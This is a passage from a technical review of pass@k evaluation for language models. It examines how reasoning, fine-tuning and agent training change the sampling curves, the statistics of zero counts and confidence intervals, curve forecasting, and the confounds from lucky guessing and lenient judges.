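The comparisons so far all involve a change in the weights. *Thinking to Recall* instead compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. It uses 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions and 1,000 from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA. The EntityQuestions sample covers only four relations with many possible answers, such as a book's author or a person's spouse. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each mode.

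Reasoning raised the curve for every model on both question sets. The gap between the curves with and without reasoning often grew with k, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at larger values of k. The gain does not seem to come from breaking questions into steps, since about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions ask for a single fact and reasoning did not clearly help more on the rest. The researchers conclude that reasoning lets models reach correct answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

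A gap that widens up to 100 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks that reasoning makes unreachable answers reachable. Suppose reasoning raises p, the chance of answering a question correctly on one attempt, from 0.002 to 0.01. The gap is less than 1 percentage point at one attempt and 45 points at 100. It grows until about 200 attempts, then shrinks to 14 points at 1,000. A study that stopped at 100 attempts would show only the widening, even though the model could reach the correct answer without reasoning. Many questions in SimpleQA Verified may have a p this low because the benchmark is hard.

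The sampling settings also favoured reasoning in the most striking case, Qwen3-32B. Following the developers' recommendations, the researchers used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with reasoning, but temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8 without it. In the Marlund example at temperature 1, a top-p cut-off of 0.8 would remove Stavanger as well as Drammen. The stricter cut-off makes the curve without reasoning level off sooner. It cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning also raised the curve for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where both modes used the same settings.

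Even identical sampling settings affect answers differently with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model draws every answer from the same set of probabilities. When it reasons, it first writes a passage that varies from sample to sample and changes the probabilities of the final answer. A town that a cut-off always removes without reasoning may become one of the most likely answers after one passage in twenty.

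To summarise a whole pair of curves in one number, *Thinking to Recall* defines a measure called Ω. If a_k is pass@k with reasoning and b_k is pass@k without it, then

$$\Omega(N)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\left(\dfrac{a_k}{b_k}-1\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}k}$$

At each k, the term in brackets is the improvement from reasoning as a fraction of the score without it. Ω is the average of these improvements, weighted by k. For example, if reasoning raises pass@1 from 20% to 30% and pass@2 from 30% to 36%, the relative improvements are 50% and 20%, and Ω(2) is (1 × 50% + 2 × 20%)/3 = 30%. With N = 100, about three-quarters of the weight falls on values of k above 50, so Ω mostly describes the right-hand half of the plot.

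Ω is a relative measure, so the same gain in points produces a higher Ω when the starting score is lower. A gain of 10 points is a 50% improvement on a score of 20% but a 17% improvement on 60%. Ω was higher for weaker models and on SimpleQA Verified. The researchers attribute this to knowledge that is harder to retrieve without reasoning, but lower starting scores would also raise Ω, so the higher values are not strong evidence for that explanation. Ω also doesn't show whether a gap between curves was growing or shrinking.

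### Filler text and recalled facts

Two experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash examined why reasoning helps. In the first, the researchers replaced each reasoning passage with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Pass@1 rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. With real reasoning, the scores were 0.279 and 0.569 on nearly the same questions, so the filler alone produced most of the gain in pass@1.

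The model may work better in the mode it uses most in training. To test this, the researchers tried a single copy of the filler sentence, which keeps the mode but removes the extra length, and found that longer filler did better. Each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, which seems to help even when the tokens carry no information. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens and declined beyond that, and filler never matched real reasoning across the whole curve.

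The second experiment tested the content of the reasoning. The researchers used another model to extract the facts stated in each reasoning passage, removed those that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts raised the curve well above the one for filler of similar length. When they replaced the reasoning passage with these facts instead, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with full reasoning.

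When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name without reasoning. With a list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. The filter allowed facts that mentioned the right answer in another context, which could have served as a hint. But the model still did better than in the filler condition when a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer.

The model can also recall false facts, which can lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of passages whose facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26% of passages containing at least one false fact. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared passages for the same question.

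No weights changed in any of these experiments, so the model had the same stored facts in every condition. A large gap can therefore persist or grow up to 100 attempts without the model learning anything. If fine-tuning taught a model to recall related facts before answering, its curves could look just like those of a model that had acquired new facts. Yang and colleagues made this less likely by telling their models to answer directly.

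### Agents with a search tool

An agent can look up what it does not know, so its curve also depends on how well it searches. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with at most T rounds of tool interaction per attempt. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 HotpotQA questions and tested it on 100 others that need two searches in sequence. To give the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the agent must first find out who directed the film. The search tool covered ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant. With one attempt and up to five rounds, the original agent scored 36.3% and the trained agent 33.5%. The curves crossed near four attempts, and at 64 the trained agent led 81% to 77%.

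This is the reverse of the crossing that Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made the agent somewhat less reliable but let it solve problems that the original agent could not solve "at any sampling budget", but the data do not support so strong a claim. The trained agent solved five questions that the original did not and failed one that the original solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. An agent with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt also has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. On 100 mathematics problems that allowed no searching and were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how many gains and losses to expect.

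Zhai and colleagues' analysis of the mechanism also suggests that training made access easier. The trained agent tried an average of 45.5 different search sequences per question, up from 40.1 before training, and found its answers in the same number of rounds. They describe the effect as a shift towards strategies the original agent already had.

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations for the same 200 questions reduced the variety to 14.7 search sequences. The resulting agent solved three questions that the original had not, but failed on seven that the original had solved, and at 64 attempts it solved 73%. The trained agents differ from each other more clearly than either differs from the original. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised fine-tuning, a split that is unlikely to arise by chance. On Minerva, Wu and colleagues had found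 the opposite order at large k. So which method gives the broader range of answers depends on what the examples contain and how far they narrow the model's behaviour.

### When supervised fine-tuning lowers factual accuracy

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model less able to recall facts it used to get right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on multiple-choice medical questions. Its medical score improved slightly, but its exact-match score fell from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA and from 19.3% to 11.6% on PopQA.

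They then tested the same facts in two ways, using a matched set of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% when the model had to produce the answer, but hardly changed when it chose from a list. Choosing from a list is easier than recalling, since a model can rule out wrong options. But the first token of the correct answer kept almost the same rank among the model's candidates, which suggests that many of the facts were still stored in the model.

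Much of the loss came from the length or format of the model's answers rather than the facts in them. Chen, Wang and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterward. In 77% of them, the answer was long or badly formatted, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. When they put four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. It would have answered some of these correctly after almost any change of prompt, because the selection favours questions on which the model was inconsistent. Still, fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased a fact that the model can recall with a new prompt.

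The evidence for real forgetting is stronger when fine-tuning teaches new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. They counted a fact as known only if the model gave it consistently under several prompts. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other known facts fell from about 93% to 78%. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so the new facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning itself.

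The model forgot old facts because the new ones resembled them, not because there were so many. After it learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between facts with similar internal representations. They reduced it from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

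Neither study bases its diagnosis on pass@k curves. Chen, Wang and colleagues distinguish erased facts from badly expressed ones by changing the prompt and the form of the question. Kaplan and colleagues call a fact forgotten when the model now answers wrongly, which does not show how much probability the right answer still has. If interference changed the model's answer for Milan's country from Italy to Greece, Italy could still be its second most likely answer.

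A pass@k curve could help fill this gap. If p for a known fact fell from 0.9 to 0.05, a single answer would usually be wrong, but 64 attempts would include the right answer 96% of the time. The fact would be harder to sample but still recoverable. If p fell to one in 100,000, even 256 attempts would include the right answer less than 1% of the time, so sampling couldn't recover the fact in practice, whether or not some trace of it remained in the weights. The grader would have to accept longer answers, or the curve would mostly measure the formatting problem that Chen, Wang and colleagues found.

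### What the patterns say about a model's limits

Several of these studies use pass@k at large k to locate the boundary of a model's abilities. Zhai and colleagues define that boundary as the set of problems a model can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Without a top-p cut-off, that set would include every problem with a finite answer, because no answer has a probability of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues avoid this by asking whether p exceeds a chosen minimum under stated settings. Such a limit depends on the prompt, the temperature, any reasoning and the rest of the procedure, as well as on the weights.

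On that understanding, a crossing too large to be chance shows that some correct answers became harder to sample under those settings, but the model may still have them. A gap like the one that remains on Boxnet at 16,384 attempts could still close with more attempts. If the curves meet, the original model may have recalled the answers or guessed them.

A gap that is still widening at the largest k sampled mainly reflects the questions that take about that many attempts to answer. Many of them have a p low enough that extra attempts keep helping one model more than the other. Finding out whether the gap will eventually close requires more sampling, which soon becomes impractical for the rarest answers.

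## What a finite number of samples can show

When none of a model's 128 answers to a question is correct, the obvious estimate of p is zero. The usual estimate of the standard error is also zero, because its formula multiplies the estimated p by 1 − p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that these estimates do not establish that the true probability is zero.

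### What a zero count rules out

A zero count does put an upper limit on p. All 128 samples miss with probability (1 − p)^128. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/128}\approx 0.023$$

If p, the chance that a single sample is correct, were above 2.3%, 128 misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 2.3% is a 95% upper bound on p. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives nearly the same bound, which is about 9% after 32 straight misses and 0.3% after 1,024.

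For a question at the bound, 128 samples have a 5% chance of all being wrong. The chance that 256 samples are all wrong is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so pass@256 is 0.9975. A model can therefore fail all 128 attempts at a question that it would almost certainly answer correctly at least once in 256.

| p | No correct answer in 128 samples | At least one correct in 40 training samples | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
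| 3% | 2% | 70% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 28% | 33% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 18% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 4% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

Yang and colleagues drew five answers per question in each of eight passes, which gives the 40 training samples. If 1,000 inaccessible@128 questions all had p = 1%, the model would answer about 330 of them correctly at least once during training, even if p never rose. With p = 0.1%, it would do so for about 40. Training can then reinforce those answers, so a model can learn from questions it had failed 128 times.

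Whether a question counts as "inaccessible" therefore depends on the number of samples. If p = 1%, the chance of seeing no correct answer is 92% in 8 samples, 28% in 128 and 0.003% in 1,024. It also depends on the sampling settings. For the Marlund question, 128 samples would contain no correct answer 2% of the time at temperature 1, but more than two-thirds of the time at temperature 0.5.

### Questions that land in the wrong group

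Chance also moves questions between neighbouring accessibility groups. Yang and colleagues sorted failed test questions into nine groups by the number of correct answers in 128 samples. A question with p = 3%, like Marlund's at temperature 1, could land in any of six:

| Correct answers in 128 samples | Chance of landing in this group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3–4 | 40% |
| 5–8 | 32% |
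| 9–16 | 2% |

In their training comparison, Yang and colleagues left out questions with one or two correct answers, which reduces the overlap between groups but doesn't remove it. A question with p = 1% still has a 28% chance of counting as inaccessible and about a 14% chance of counting as partially accessible.

Each group is therefore a mixture, so its repair rate is harder to interpret. Suppose a model fails 1,000 questions under greedy decoding, half with p = 0 and half with p = 1%. About 138 of the second half would have no correct answer in 128 samples, so the zero group would contain 638 questions. If training repaired 30% of those 138 and none of the others, the group's repair rate would be 6.5%. Yang and colleagues measured 6–13% for their zero group, so all of its repairs could have come from questions that the model would usually have answered correctly at least once in a few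 hundred samples.

### Sampling the failures again

If researchers select questions because a model failed them, the model will tend to do better on them the next time, even without training, because some of the failures were due to chance. This is regression to the mean. For example, of 1,000 questions with p = 1%, about 276 will have no correct answer in 128 samples per question. Another 128 samples per question from the same model would produce at least one correct answer on about 200 of those 276.

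This selection effect can be nearly as large as a published improvement. In the curriculum study by Cai and colleagues, trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had failed in 256 attempts. If the original models had a 0.2% chance of solving each of those problems per attempt, they would have solved about 216 of them in another 256 attempts at each. Selection cannot explain the whole improvement, because the trained models also failed fewer problems overall.

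Choosing questions with one batch of samples and measuring them with another avoids this problem. A second batch from the model before training shows how many questions would appear repaired by chance. It could also show whether the zero-group questions that training repaired were already easier for the model to recall than the rest.

Yang and colleagues recorded near-zero rewards early in training on inaccessible@128 questions. Those rewards came from new samples, so they are free of this bias, which means the average p in that group really was low. But the same average could arise if most of the questions had a similar p or if a few had a much higher one.

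### Errors along a curve

The number of correct answers among the samples for a question determines the whole estimated curve for that question. If one of ten sampled answers is correct, the estimates are 10% for pass@1, 50% for pass@5 and 100% for pass@10. If that answer was lucky, all three are too high. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that estimates at different k are therefore not independent. A trained model's lead at nine values of k should not be counted as nine independent results.

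The size of the error also changes along the curve. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the unbiased estimator for one question:

$$\text{Var}=\sum_{r=1}^{k}w_r\left[(1-p)^{2k-r}-(1-p)^{2k}\right]$$

The estimator averages over every set of k answers that can be drawn from the n samples. The weight w_r is the chance that two randomly chosen sets share exactly r answers, and it depends only on n and k. The bracketed term is how much sharing those r answers raises the chance that both sets fail. For a question with p = 1% and 128 samples, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points at k = 1 and 45 points at k = 128.

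Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but the choice of questions adds uncertainty of its own. For the average success rate over M questions with n samples each, the variance is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\text{E}[p(1-p)]}{nM}$$

where τ² is the variance of p across questions. More samples per question shrink only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 questions with 20 attempts each and found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as if each came from a different question gave 2.5 points, which is far too small. The first term matters for conclusions about factual questions in general. For conclusions about only the questions on the benchmark, it drops out.

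A comparison of two models needs an interval for the gap between them, and both models should answer the same questions. Orly and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to compare sampling strategies. The same procedure works for models before and after training:

1. Draw questions at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each question drawn, take the counts of correct answers from both models.
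3. Recompute both curves and the gap at every k.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the gaps at each k.

Pairing means testing both models on the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both curves. Suppose that, on 3,300 questions, training raises the share solved within 256 attempts from 74% to 76%, with 165 questions gained and 99 lost. If the two scores are treated as coming from different questions, the 95% interval for the increase is about −0.1 to 4.1 points. The paired interval is 1.0 to 3.0 points. With the same proportions on 100 questions, the paired interval would be −3.5 to 7.5 points.

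Resampling the answers to each question separately would bring back the zero-count problem, because resampling 128 wrong answers always gives 128 wrong answers. Neither method accounts for differences between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training the model more than once.

Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks that require tools. Average success rates rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. At k = 5 and k = 20, the 95% intervals for the gap included zero. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. An interval that includes zero fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed. An interval of −1 to 1 point would be good evidence that the two curves had met, but with an interval of −8 to 10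 points, a gap of several points could remain.

### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of each model's average success rate. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely before any sampling. After c correct answers in n samples, the estimate of p for that question is

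$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

For 0 correct answers in 128, this gives 0.8%, with a standard deviation above zero. The model's score is the average over questions, and it comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability under the prior. If the intervals for two models overlap, Hariri and colleagues advise against ranking one above the other. They also give a less strict test, which divides the difference between the scores by the standard deviation of that difference and requires a ratio of at least 1.645 for 95% confidence in the ranking.

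With a uniform prior, their score ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Their main result is that this order settles faster than one based on pass@k. For 11 models, it settled after an average of 44 samples per question on one mathematics competition and 27 on another, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. On a third competition, the order often failed to settle within 80 samples. In a simulation with 30 questions, it took 199 samples per question to separate two models with true average accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%.

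The comparison favours average accuracy because the "correct" order is the order by average accuracy, measured after 80 samples in the real data and calculated from the known probabilities in the simulation. Pass@k at large k instead measures how many questions have a small but useful p. The results are a good reason not to rank models by pass@8 on 30 questions, but they provide little evidence about whether to plot curves before and after training.

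The same method can estimate pass@k, but the result then depends much more on the prior. Even if a model answers a question correctly in none of 128 samples, a uniform prior implies an expected pass@256 of 66%. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1 and gives 42%.

Hariri and colleagues also suggest using results from a base model as the prior for its fine-tuned version. In their simulations, a small amount of earlier data helped rank updated models, but too much made the ranking worse. Such a prior would be a mistake when comparing a model before and after training, because it would pull the two curves together and partly create the convergence researchers were looking for.

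### Forecasting beyond the samples drawn

Because drawing many samples takes a lot of compute, researchers sometimes extend a curve beyond the number of samples they have drawn. Kazdan and colleagues describe a common way to do this, which is to plot the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, fit a straight line and extend it. If pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 40%, the line rises fourfold with every tenfold increase in k and reaches 160% at k = 100. They often saw forecasts above 100%, which they capped.

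A line fitted to the logarithm of −ln(pass@k), the quantity in the power law described earlier, cannot exceed 100%. It still has other problems. Ordinary line fitting assumes that the points have independent errors of equal size, and points on a pass@k curve have neither. The power law may also appear only at large k, or not at all. Suppose the unsolved share is

$$\frac{0.9}{k}+\frac{0.05}{k^{0.1}}$$

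The first term is larger at small k, but the second shrinks much more slowly and eventually becomes the larger of the two. On logarithmic axes, a line through the values at k = 1 and k = 8 predicts that 0.2% of questions will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 2.6%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model how p varies across questions. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of correct answers to each question then follows a beta-binomial distribution. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and forecast

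$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. Because the fit uses counts, it treats 0 correct out of 10 differently from 0 out of 1,000.

They also draw more samples for hard questions. Each new sample goes to the question with the fewest correct answers so far, and ties go to the question with the fewest attempts. More samples on easy questions would help little, because their exact p barely affects pass@k at large k. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of samples for a question is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). This peaks at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.05% for a forecast of pass@1000.

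In one simulation, they forecast pass@1000 for 64 questions from only 256 samples in total. Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives the typical error in percentage points:

| Method | Equal sampling | More samples on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Earlier fit by Schaeffer and colleagues, extended to forecasting | 17 | 5 |

The simulation suited the beta-binomial fit because it drew p uniformly between 0 and 1, and the uniform distribution is a beta distribution. On real data from programming, mathematics and attempts to bypass safety training, the mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of the alternatives for some models, which means the typical error was about three times smaller. The extra sampling of hard questions helps little when most questions are hard, so it would probably add little on SimpleQA.

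Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, checked beta-binomial forecasts against Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 answers per problem. They calculated the results that 64 samples per problem would give without the noise from having a limited number of problems, and forecast the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Problems and Llama 3 model | Forecast unsolved share | Estimate from 10,000 answers |
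|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| MATH, 70B | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), 70B | 0.001% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), 70B | 72.3% | 68.1% |

On GSM8K, the model solved one of the 127 problems 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth beta distribution cannot represent one isolated hard problem. The forecast is off by a factor of about 200 but by only 0.2 percentage points, which would matter little on a pass@k plot. The errors of 1 to 4 points on the other sets could easily hide a small gap between two models or create a false one.

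### Why no fit can tell zero from almost zero

Singh and Singh prove that n samples per question generally do not determine pass@k for k above n, even with unlimited questions from the same source, because different distributions of p can produce the same counts. Estimating pass@k beyond n therefore requires assumptions, whichever curve-fitting method is used.

Suppose p, the chance that a sample is correct, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on one benchmark, while on another it is 21.1% for half the questions and 78.9% for the rest. With three samples per question, both benchmarks are expected to have equal shares of questions with 0, 1, 2 and 3 correct answers. After 30 attempts, however, 3.2% of questions are expected to remain unsolved on the first benchmark and only 0.04% on the second. Adding questions would measure the shares more precisely, but three samples per question still couldn't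 distinguish the benchmarks because the expected shares are the same.

Taking more samples per question reduces the uncertainty. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, Singh and Singh found that 16 samples per problem were compatible with an unsolved share between 0.09% and 16.8% at k = 1,000. With 64 samples, the range narrowed to 6.6–6.8%. These ranges assume that the researchers know the distribution of counts exactly. With 128 problems and 16 samples each, a simple 95% interval that makes no assumption about the distribution's shape typically ran from almost 0% to 42%.

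The extreme case is telling p = 0 apart from a very small p. Suppose every question in one set of 1,000 has p = 0, and every question in a second set of 1,000 has p = one in a million. With 128 samples per question, there is an 88% chance that the second set will also have no correct answers, which would make the data from the two sets identical. After ten million attempts per question, the model would have solved almost all of the second set and none of the first. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same limit. With n samples per question, the data can show how many questions have a p below about 1/n, but not how far below.

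Any forecast of pass@k has to assume how the questions' success probabilities, p, are distributed near zero. A beta distribution puts no questions at exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. When Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark with half its questions at p = 0.3 and half at zero, the true pass@1000 was 50%, but forecasts based on sampling every question equally were too high. They also tried a version that allows a separate group of questions at p = 0, but the estimated size of that group still depends on the shape assumed for the rest of the distribution.

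### A reporting checklist

- Give the prompt, temperature, top-p, length limit, grader and number of samples for both models.
- Draw two to four times as many answers per question as the largest k on the plot, as *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* advises.
- Report a zero count with its budget and upper bound, for example "0 of 128, p below 2.3%".
- Use separate samples to select questions and to measure them, and resample the before-training model as a control.
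- Show a paired 95% interval for the gap at each k, above all at the largest.
- Count questions gained and lost as well as the net gap.
- Say how many times the training was run.
- Keep direct estimates up to n samples apart from forecasts beyond n, and state what each forecast assumes about p.

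## Correct answers without knowledge, and knowledge without correct answers

Better statistics give a more accurate estimate of pass@k, but they can't show why an answer was correct. Suppose a model is asked which country a person was born in and guesses evenly among 50 countries, one of which is correct. It has a 2% chance of being right on each attempt and a 99.4% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Its pass@256 on such questions would be almost perfect even if it had never seen any of the people's names.

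The effect of guessing depends on how many answers are possible:

| Possible answers | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 28% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 8% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, stop their curves at 32 attempts because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck. For many factual questions, 32 attempts would still allow too many lucky guesses. Random guessing among 50 possible answers has a 48% chance of producing the correct one within 32 attempts.

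### A mathematics task with 30 possible answers

Dragoi and colleagues illustrate how a model can answer correctly without knowledge, using probability exercises from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every test problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Luck alone could explain this result, because the problems had only 30 different correct answers among them. A model that guessed evenly among those 30 would solve 99.98% of the problems within 256 attempts.

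The model looked much weaker under Cover@τ, the share of questions it gets right at least a fraction τ of the time. Its score had fallen sharply by τ = 0.2. On a version of the task with problems unlike those used for training, the original model clearly beat the trained models at large k. It also did well at τ below 0.01, but its score had dropped significantly once τ reached 0.025.

Dragoi and colleagues also averaged results over five OMEGA tasks, again using problems unlike the training ones:

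| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov (a method that preserves variety) | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The original model solved 15% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1% at least four-fifths of the time. The models trained with GRPO and GSPO had almost the same pass@1, but the GRPO model solved more problems occasionally and the GSPO model solved more problems reliably.

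A high threshold excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes stored facts that the model rarely produces, and those facts matter most in a study of recall.

### Checking the reasoning by hand

In mathematics, researchers can read a model's solution to check whether it reached the answer through sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues did this to test whether the original models succeeded at large k by guessing. They first had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answer the AIME24 competition problems without reasoning, to identify and remove those that were easy to guess. They kept the problems it usually got right this way, since these were probably just easy. The curves for the remaining problems looked much like the earlier ones.

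They then read every solution that reached a correct answer on the hardest problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%. The original model answered seven of these problems correctly. One case was ambiguous, and the model had at least one valid solution for five of the other six. The trained model answered six correctly and had at least one valid solution for four.

This is good evidence that the original model could solve some hard problems, but the numbers are small. One valid solution per problem also doesn't show how many of the other correct answers were lucky.

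Weaker models can be much more likely to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. One solution went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, which happened to be the right answer. By contrast, Brown and colleagues checked 105 solutions with correct answers to grade-school problems by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that the reasoning was valid in more than 90%. Most mathematics benchmarks would not detect this difference because they compare only final answers, as Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*.

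A short factual answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or guessed. If a model answers "Drammen", it could have remembered the fact or picked a Norwegian town at random. Researchers could ask the model to explain its reasoning first and then examine the explanation, but reasoning can itself make a fact easier to recall, so the curve would describe a different task.

### Measuring how well a guesser would do

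Researchers can compare the model with a guesser instead of checking individual answers. Yona and colleagues built one for EntityQuestions that ignores the subject of the question and lists the most common answers to that kind of question in the dataset's training portion, starting with the most frequent. For example, when asked what position a footballer plays, it lists the most common positions first.

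They compared this list with 1,000 samples per question from four Gemma and Gemini models, using 128 questions spread over all 24 relations. At large enough k, the list scored higher than every model. They also compared the list with Gemini Flash on six individual relations. The list did better on the relations with the fewest different answers, such as playing positions, which had 52 in the training data. The model did better on those with the most, such as people's children, which had 9,608.

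To show how much a model adds beyond guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale its score:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{model}-\text{list}}{1-\text{list}}$$

If the list finds 60% of the answers and the model finds 80%, the normalised score is 0.5. A negative score means the model did worse than the list.

The list has an unfair advantage because it never repeats a guess. If there are 50 possible countries, listing them all always includes the right one, while 50 random guesses include it only 64% of the time. A model that keeps repeating the same answers can therefore score lower than the list even if it encodes more factual knowledge.

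Yona and colleagues also took 10 samples from the model and then switched to the list. On EntityQuestions, this mixture beat either one alone at large k. They suggest that models either know an answer or can do little better than an informed guess. If so, guessing would account for most of the rise in a pass@k curve on factual questions after the first few samples, including the rise that lets the original model catch up with the fine-tuned one. But this result doesn't establish that, because the list may include the same answers that the model would eventually have recalled.

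Lucky guesses are less likely when questions have many possible answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sorted the 24 relations in EntityQuestions by whether the answers were hard to guess and whether each question had a single, unambiguous answer. Only five relations met both conditions: a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label, a book's author, a person's spouse and a person's child. Capitals were too easy to guess because there are only about 200 of them, and occupations because some are so common. Birthplaces are hard to guess but ambiguous, since the answer could be a town, a region or a country.

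Questions without a template can also be easy to guess. Yona and colleagues give the example "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" from Natural Questions. A model could find the answer, giraffe, by working through the land mammals it knows.

Another control would use the model's own answers about a different subject:

1. Pair each question with several others of the same kind, about similar subjects whose correct answers are different.
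2. Sample the same number of answers to each, with the same settings.
3. Grade those answers against the original question's reference.
4. Plot the result next to the ordinary curve, for the model before and after training.

Unlike the list, this baseline repeats answers as often as the model does. Suppose Drammen makes up 3% of the answers about Edda Marlund and 1% of the answers about other composers with Norwegian-sounding names. Her name makes Drammen three times as likely, which a guess based on nationality would not explain. With 16 attempts, Drammen would appear at least once 39% of the time for Marlund and 15% of the time for the others. With 256 attempts, those figures would be 99.96% and 92%, so the comparison is much more informative at small k.

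A single question would be too noisy for this comparison, because 3% and 1% of 128 samples are only about four answers and one. Across thousands of questions, the comparison could show what training had changed. If the baseline rose as much as the ordinary curve, the model had probably become better at guessing, but if only the ordinary curve rose, the improvement was specific to the subjects in the questions. The substitutes have to resemble the original subject, because comparing Marlund with Brazilian footballers would make a guess based on her name look like recall.

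### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

Even a model that never gives the right answer can score at large k if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge rejects a fraction m of correct answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. The share of samples it marks correct is then

$$(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If the model never answers a question correctly, p is zero, but the judge may still wrongly mark a fraction f of its samples correct. With f = 0.5%, these errors add only half a percentage point to pass@1 for that question, but at k = 256 the question counts as solved 72% of the time.

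This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. But a judge may give the same verdict every time "Bergen" is the answer to a given question, so the number of different wrong answers matters more than the number of samples. If 256 samples contain only 20 different wrong answers and the judge accepts 0.5% of such answers, the chance of a false credit falls to about 10%.

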